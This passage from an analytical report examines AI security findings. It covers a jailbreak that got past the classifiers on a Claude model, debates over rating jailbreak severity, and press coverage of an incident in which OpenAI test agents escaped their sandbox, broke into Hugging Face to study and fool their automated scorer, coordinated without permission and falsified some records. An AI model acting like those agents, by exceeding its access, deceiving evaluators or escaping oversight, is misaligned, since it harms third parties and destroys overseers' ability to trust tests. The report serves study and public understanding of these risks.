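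Measuring the effect of a deadline would require comparing repair times for similar flaws reported with and without one. Outsiders can't do this for jailbreaks, because companies don't reveal how quickly they respond. The clearinghouse's proposed figures on repair times would help. For now, most of the evidence is individual cases that somebody chose to publish, and a vendor that quietly fixes a flaw in a week is less likely to appear among them than one that ignores it for months.

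Publishing a flaw before it is fixed also creates risk, mainly for users. Adversa withheld the working attack text, but its article still described the technique to anyone who wanted to recreate it. Companies that build their own agents could use that description to add protections, but people using Grok could not repair it themselves. Their safest option was to stop asking it to read unfamiliar web pages.

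## The demonstration that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a demonstration led the US Commerce Department to bar all foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down worldwide. The demonstration was a private report by researchers at Amazon, not a conference talk. Officials heard about it by phone, and the public learned what it contained only from people who had read it.

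No other AI security demonstration has so clearly led a government to act. In the Jeep case, the carmaker announced the recall itself, but the US government issued its order against Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call. This was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS. The government acted on one reported bypass, even though it, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the release and, according to Anthropic, none of them had found a general way around them.

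### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

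On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, but it is unclear what they added. CNAS wrote that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

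Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 pm. It covered every foreign national, including people living in the US and Anthropic's own staff, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm.

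On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What the Amazon report contained

The fullest public descriptions of the report come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several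 manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit, but she may be describing the same code, because a script that tests a repair often works by attacking the flaw.

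That overlap is why the two sides could read the same report so differently. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that Fable 5 had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

### Why officials took it seriously

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking ability. Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

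Officials could not have known on that Friday how far the bypass reached, and they had reason to fear that it would spread. In April, AISI took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card reported that AISI had also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A government can restore a suspended model if it proves safe, but it can't recall a dangerous method once criminals have it.

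The source of the warning also made it more credible. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. But its motives are still unclear. Amazon said governments often seek its advice on security risks, while Axios reported that Amazon had placed the call. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

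Finally, officials thought Anthropic was too dismissive. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic then took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the technique, which gives the complaint some support.

### The objections

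Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models could produce the same results. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over each one would halt all new releases. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. A policy therefore has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

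Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had found a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that a model that couldn't help with this would be much less useful to them. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered vulnerability reporting. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

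She also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's repair suggests that she was half right. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts the technique. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The Resilient Cyber article reports that using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks triggered its safeguards, and the system switched to an older model.

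Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what AI models can do in general, but not about what Amazon found. The signers were also asking for the return of tools that people in their field use.

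Moussouris had interests of her own. Her company sells help with handling vulnerability reports, and she had opposed broad export controls for years. But she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. Her description may be accurate, but Anthropic chose her and had the most to gain from a favourable review.

The order was also much broader than the stated danger required. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, yet the order also covered allies. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. OpenAI's Daybreak, which CyberScoop says has similar abilities, faced no restriction. An administration official said this was because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

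Amazon's report started the events that led to the order, but it probably doesn't explain the whole response, and politics may also have played a part. The administration had long been in conflict with Anthropic over the use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether security concerns were the real reason for the decision. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have helped provoke the order.

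### What weaker models can show

Anthropic tested its main objection by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit.

This is strong evidence that, for those tasks, a jailbroken Fable 5 doesn't give attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, since they need only one widely available model that can produce the exploit. Kimi also comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot, so taking Fable 5 offline could not have kept that exploit from foreign adversaries.

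The comparison can't show what the same bypass would do on harder tasks. Tasks that every model can complete, like those in a saturated benchmark, don't reveal which model is the most capable. Some of the flaws in Amazon's report were already public, so the models may have learned about them in training. Officials were worried about abilities that only Mythos had, and tests on easy flaws could not show whether the bypass unlocked them.

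A better test would give Fable 5, with the bypass, newly planted flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found them, the bypass would be unlocking abilities that the public did not already have. If it refused or failed, that would be evidence against the officials' fear, at least for flaws of that kind. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its published results cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers had also tried Mythos and Opus, so they may already have had part of the answer.

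It also matters how often each model succeeds. Suppose Fable 5 produced a working exploit in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model in one out of ten. Given ten independent attempts, the weaker model would still have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and a tester could truthfully report that both models could do it. The difference would matter a great deal to someone attacking thousands of programs. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts.

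On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models could match what Amazon's report showed. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but a neutral laboratory with access to the report could have repeated it. That probably wouldn't have taken long, given how quickly Anthropic did it.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards before Fable 5 returned and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic didn't claim that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber read it that way. FAR.AI's researchers also failed to jailbreak Fable 5 in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but they published their results four weeks after the new classifier went into use, so the results are weak evidence about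 the version that Amazon tested.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needed an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 3 July, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), resembles the severity scores the software industry gives ordinary flaws. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

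An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The last column applies them to the public descriptions of Amazon's finding.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or types of attack | More than one flaw, but the range is unclear |
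| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Private at first, public by 15 June |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to block it, but may not lower it.

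On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon found and that led the government to act would therefore be rated CJS-0, or informational, regardless of the other three axes.

If an assessor decided that Fable 5 needed slightly less guidance than the weaker models and gave one point for capability gain, the other three scores would count in full. For a broad, easy and well-known technique, that point could raise the result from CJS-0 to a high total. Most of the argument over a jailbreak will therefore be about whether its capability gain is zero or slightly more.

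Amazon's technique is hard to score for discoverability. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is simple enough for anyone to stumble on, and Amazon's seems to fit both descriptions. It would have earned full marks anyway once Moussouris and *Fortune* had published the request, so her defence of Fable 5 could have raised the jailbreak's score, even though she was playing the jailbreak down.

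A CJS-0 rating also doesn't mean that the safeguards worked. In the document that introduced the scale, Anthropic classes fixing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. Fable 5 blocks much of that low-risk work only as a safety margin. But Anthropic considers developing exploits high-risk and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. The one exploit in Amazon's report seems to have got past a block that Anthropic wanted to hold, even if the exploit itself was harmless. Anthropic's phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a fair description of the rest of the report, but a less convincing one of the exploit.

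### How the baseline decides the level

Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

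This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since there is little point in rushing to hide something that everyone has. But careful researchers often test on known flaws because these are safer and easier to check, as Amazon did for part of its report. An assessor who looks only at what the model found will always score such a demonstration zero, even if the same technique would uncover unknown flaws. Testing on difficult planted flaws would avoid this problem.

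Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can also fall even if nobody fixes it. Moussouris expected many other models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Once they did, a jailbreak that was serious in June could be rated informational by winter, even though attackers would be just as capable as before.

The baseline can rise gradually, too. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10% more capable than the last, and assessors dismiss every step as negligible. After ten models, attackers would be about 2.6 times as capable (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), and no assessor would have recorded a serious jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, calls this "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A fixed baseline would prevent it, but could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards.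 The Forum did not choose between a fixed and a moving baseline.

Other scales treat shared weaknesses differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a technique a higher score when it works on more companies' models. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that worked on ten equally capable models could score low for each if assessors counted the other nine as existing tools. A company deciding what to fix first might accept that result, but a government worried about total danger probably shouldn't.

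### Who decides the score

CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also uses four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one request, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting material or behaviour is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
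- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The "unlocks" rating is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", but a low score on it doesn't settle the assessment. A universal jailbreak would still stand out even if the researchers had used it only to obtain harmless answers. The "depth" rating has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale and would have been useful in June. Mythos was notable for finding several flaws and combining them into an attack without help, whereas people had to carry out several of the steps in Amazon's demonstration. Judging by the public account, Amazon's finding would probably rate low on depth.

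The bigger difference is who does the scoring. Anthropic proposed using its scale to decide its own response. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and recommend a proportionate response. The options would range from a patch, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. In June, the government went almost straight to cutting off access.

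Both arrangements have a conflict of interest. A vendor benefits from a low score, and Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, so under CNAS's plan, an administration in conflict with Anthropic would have judged the evidence for its own decision. An independent clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have less at stake.

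Resilient Cyber would prefer to give the job to an existing standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit that has been developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but so are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The article also objects that no score for a jailbreak alone can capture the risk to a particular customer, because the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

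In June, very few people had the evidence that even a neutral assessor would need. Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic said the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic itself published its conclusions about weaker models without the full tasks and results, so outsiders couldn't calculate the capability gain themselves.

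A shared scale could still have narrowed the disagreement. Officials would have had to specify what the bypass let an attacker do that GPT-5.5 did not, and Anthropic would have had to defend a score of zero to someone who could rerun the test.

### After the model returned

To get its models back, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is consistent with one person's fear, expressed to Axios, that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic said it wanted regulation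 that applied equally to all leading developers.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the shutdown, because Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed closed even though the risks there are at least as serious. If they are right, Amazon's private report made it easier for other researchers to publish.

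In October, Anthropic addressed part of the harm to defenders. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, with less blocking than ordinary users face. The program resembles the identity checks that CNAS had suggested as an alternative to a shutdown, and it makes strict safeguards on the public model easier to justify.

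Support for a common scale also continued. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported Anthropic's draft and urged other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the proposal has broader backing than Anthropic's draft, but it still comes from the companies whose models it would rate.

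## How the press reports AI security findings

Most people learn about AI security from the news, and reporters find demonstrations much easier to cover than benchmarks. A demonstration has a victim, a product and a date, and in the Jeep case a reporter was driving. The percentage from a benchmark means little unless the story also explains what the tests were, how many there were and what counted as a success.

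Headlines tend to omit those details. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* covered ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws. The headline gave neither that number nor a success rate. It also used the word "autonomously", although the story reported a result that Mythos had achieved with occasional human hints. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) presented the same benchmark as a contest that Mythos had won. Readers can easily understand a ranking, but they can't judge from it how much to worry about either model. The 87% claim about GPT-4 likewise spread without mention of the 15 flaws and five attempts it was based on.

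### Four results from one benchmark

*ExploitGym*, published in May 2026, shows how much a headline could change depending on which number a reporter picked. The benchmark gives an AI agent a known flaw in real software and two hours to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves that it has broken in by retrieving a secret. A second AI then checks whether the agent used the flaw it was given or found another way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got these results:

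| What counted as a success | Successes | Share of 898 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in by any route, with the software's standard defences off | 210 | 23% |
| Breaking in through the given flaw, with those defences off | 120 | 13% |
| Breaking in through the given flaw, with those defences on | 21 | 2% |
| Breaking in at all, with OpenAI's usual safety filters on | 0 | 0% |

The researchers led with the figure of 120. The 21 is more relevant to well-protected software, and it comes from retesting only the tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved. For what an ordinary customer could do with the model, the zero is a better indicator, though it doesn't cover people who get around the filters.

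The choice of measure also affects the gap between the models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 on the main measure, but only by 226 to 210 when any route counted.

Even the denominator is uncertain, because the researchers had no working attack for many of the tasks and warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Excluding those would raise GPT-5.5's rate from 13% to 17%, but some of them may just be very hard, so the correct figure is probably in between.

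### What studies of AI news have found

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied which AI risks the press covers. They collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI and to help sort the harmful effects by type of risk.

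Overall, outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks more than any other type, though those in Israel and India gave them much less attention than outlets elsewhere. In the US, left-leaning outlets also wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse. The outlets people follow may therefore affect how much they think AI helps criminals.

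Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their final list, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news. They measured which risks appeared in the news but not whether the stories were accurate or relied on demonstrations or benchmarks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, noted that most studies of AI news had not addressed risk at all. Comparable studies of how reporters cover software flaws are hard to find.

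News coverage also affects the counts of real attacks. Allaham and colleagues point out that many of the AI Incident Database's sources are newspaper articles. If reporters prefer incidents involving famous companies, the database will overrepresent those incidents. It is therefore not a fully independent way to check whether the press exaggerates a danger.

### From a security notice to "went rogue"

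In July 2026, the ExploitGym benchmark became part of a news story about a real break-in. OpenAI was using it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents running on the two models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause. Two OpenAI employees, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, described the incident at Black Hat on 5 August. Wallace also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* and SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) covered the talk. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

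Each account contained both strong and cautious wording:

| Account | Stronger wording | More cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark paper, May | "no longer a hypothetical capability" | "not yet reliable across all targets" |
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | "no longer theoretical" | "a limited set of internal datasets" |
| OpenAI's notice, 21 July | "an unprecedented cyber incident" | "a rather narrow testing goal" |
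| Black Hat talk, 5 August | "a watershed moment for computer security" | an "unintended side effect" of testing |
| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | "a critical shift in the security landscape" | "an outlier scenario" |

The paper and Hugging Face's notice made nearly the same claim, that AI can now carry out attacks by itself, but some people first heard it because of the break-in. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a popular blog about AI, first saw the paper after the incident led him to it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quoted the paper and both companies' notices at length, so readers could compare the wording.

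Most headlines were stronger than OpenAI's own, which was "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stayed fairly close to OpenAI's announcement. On the same day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) added the word "secretly" in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. By the next day, "rogue" was the usual word, as in Nolan's Fortune story *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whose headline also called the incident a "wake-up call".

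OpenAI's notice never used the word "rogue", but several outlets attributed the word to the company. Fatimah (2026) did so in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* for the German broadcaster DW, as did a Reuters story published by FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). The verbs in headlines also varied, although all of these stories drew on the same notice. Scientific American used "admits", which suggests a confession, in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, while WNYC used "blamed", which suggests an excuse, in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

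"Rogue" is accurate in the sense that the agents did things nobody had authorised, but it could mislead readers into thinking that they had turned against OpenAI, when they were trying to pass its test. The company later moved some way towards the reporters' view. In September, it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the break-in mainly as a security issue but now attributed it to "misaligned strategies", meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways their developers did not intend.

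Reporters also repeated errors and ambiguities from the companies. OpenAI at first called its research model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon have access. Axios repeated the term, and a week later OpenAI said it had never planned to release the model. Hugging Face's notice put the number of actions by the attacker at both "many thousands" and "tens of thousands", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used the larger figure. The Decoder reported that a later forensic count found about 17,600. Dubach objected in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Readers can't tell from the total how many of those actions achieved anything.

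Some stories made the damage sound more widespread than the companies did. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had "infiltrated more than just Hugging Face." It also wrote that the cloud company Modal Labs said an agent had accessed its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents entered one Modal customer's application, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

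OpenAI's technical report is most alarming about the attacks other organisations should expect. It is more reassuring about OpenAI's own models, whose behaviour it attributes to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Both statements could be true, but OpenAI benefits from each, because fear of AI attacks helps to sell AI defences and customers are more likely to trust a model if its misbehaviour was a fluke. The report also replaces the July notice's "unprecedented" with the narrower claim that this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

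### What the agents wanted

Early coverage generally reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

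The danger depends partly on the model's motive. A model that steals answers makes one test useless, while one that studies its examiner in order to deceive it may also undermine the next test, including one meant to measure safety. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. More reassuringly, OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors use.

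Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explained that the common account of the models' motive was wrong. The mistake began with OpenAI, which said in its July notice that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Reporters repeated this explanation accurately. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the investigators' findings, still described the agents as trying to steal solutions.

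Forlini also listed things OpenAI left out, including the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how much the wording of the task encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's report quotes very little of what the agents wrote to one another. Readers can find more in the investigators' report, which reproduces messages and passages of the agents' reasoning, or in coverage of the Black Hat talk.

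The investigation also supplied numbers that the first headlines lacked. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part, but about 58% of those that communicated did. The behaviour therefore seems to have been rare overall but to have spread easily among agents in contact, which a headline about a single rogue model doesn't convey.

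This was the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it was not fully independent. OpenAI invited the investigators, gave them access on six days and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

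Their evidence was still substantial, with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and reasoned. They had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read most of it. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's technical report or the Black Hat talk. Their work therefore supports the claim that the agents organised the attack themselves, but not everything the speakers said about it.

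### A watershed or an old lesson?

Dalton's full claim at Black Hat was that the incident was a watershed for the security industry and for OpenAI. Axios went further and itself described the agents' actions as "genius-level". The Internet Storm Center at SANS, which trains security professionals, was calmer. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after OpenAI's July notice, it concluded that the "durable takeaways are older than the headline".

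Dalton had good evidence that something new had happened. The agents found previously unknown flaws and broke into a real company's systems without human direction. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before anyone knew OpenAI was involved, so the story is very unlikely to have been made up. Willison argued that people who dismissed it as marketing would have to believe Hugging Face was part of the deception. The later investigation added evidence of how the agents had organised themselves.

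SANS argued that companies should respond with familiar precautions, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what a stolen password can open, though it did not deny that the autonomy was new. OpenAI also wrote that the basics of security "remain as vital as ever", and its report supports this. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, an alert led staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym test, and they decided that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge told the BBC that OpenAI apparently "didn't make a secure enough sandbox" (an isolated environment for testing software), in remarks republished by Hiru News.

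Two of SANS's other arguments now look weaker. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it, which was sensible in July, but the outside investigation has since confirmed much of the story. SANS also pointed out that the strongest models solved only 10–20% of tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. Those scores, from May, came from older models with two hours per task. OpenAI's July tests used newer models and sometimes let them reason for far longer than its customers can, so the May scores were a poor guide to what the newer models could do.

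The two views are mostly compatible, because Dalton described a new kind of attacker and SANS described how to keep one out. They differ more on how much will change. Dalton expected criminals to use groups of AI agents deliberately "in the near future". The incident shows that such an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence about when criminals will carry one out, because the main model was not publicly available and OpenAI paid for the computing power.

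OpenAI also reported that in early experiments, its normal product settings made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their test. That is reassuring about customers who use its products normally, but it is little evidence of what criminals could do, since they would try to get around those settings or use a model without them.

### Does coverage change beliefs or decisions?

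Companies made some large decisions within days of the July headlines. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dozens of companies then formed an alliance to build open-source security tools.

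The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, but both sides of the debate about open models found support in it. Supporters of open models could argue that defenders need them, because Hugging Face had investigated the break-in with an open-weight Chinese model after commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code. Perrigo wrote that open models were widely thought to be three to six months behind, and AI safety advocates feared that they would soon be able to do what OpenAI's had done.

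The effect of the coverage itself is hard to judge. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models, so the companies already had a reason to organise. Many of them could also read the notices directly and didn't need the press to learn what had happened. OpenAI's decision to slow some research to improve security, which Dalton announced at Black Hat, followed from its own investigation, and the order against Fable 5 came before the headlines about it.

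There is even less evidence about beliefs. Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research showing that news coverage influences public opinion, especially about new technologies, but their own study analysed articles, not readers. Measuring the effect of the July coverage would require a survey of the same people before and after it, and no such survey seems to exist. No one appears to have counted how many companies changed their defences because of the coverage either.

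Benchmark scores can mislead even people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so even carefully reported scores could hide how much better Mythos was at developing attacks. Some commentators who doubted Mythos's abilities had also been discussing an earlier version of the model.

An experiment could show whether the wording of news coverage affects how readers judge AI security risk. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same article under either OpenAI's headline about a "security incident" or one about a model that "went rogue", then ask how likely they think an AI attack on their employer is. They could also tell some readers that GPT-5.5 exploited 120 real flaws and others that it exploited 13% of the flaws in a test. To find out whether coverage changes decisions, they could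 ask security managers to divide a fixed budget after reading one of the versions.

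## Which research gets done and which dangers get overlooked

Reporters can cover only the flaws that researchers have chosen to study, and researchers choose partly by what they can publish or present. They appear to publish more papers on attacks against AI systems than on defences. Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited by 16 academic reviews of AI security and privacy.

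### How large is the imbalance?

Zhang counted a paper as an attack if it mainly found, demonstrated or improved a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited such exploits. Zhang usually decided from the title and the review's description of the paper, and used the abstract in unclear cases. Surveys, datasets and benchmarks went into a third group, which Zhang left out, so the count does not compare demonstrations with benchmarks.

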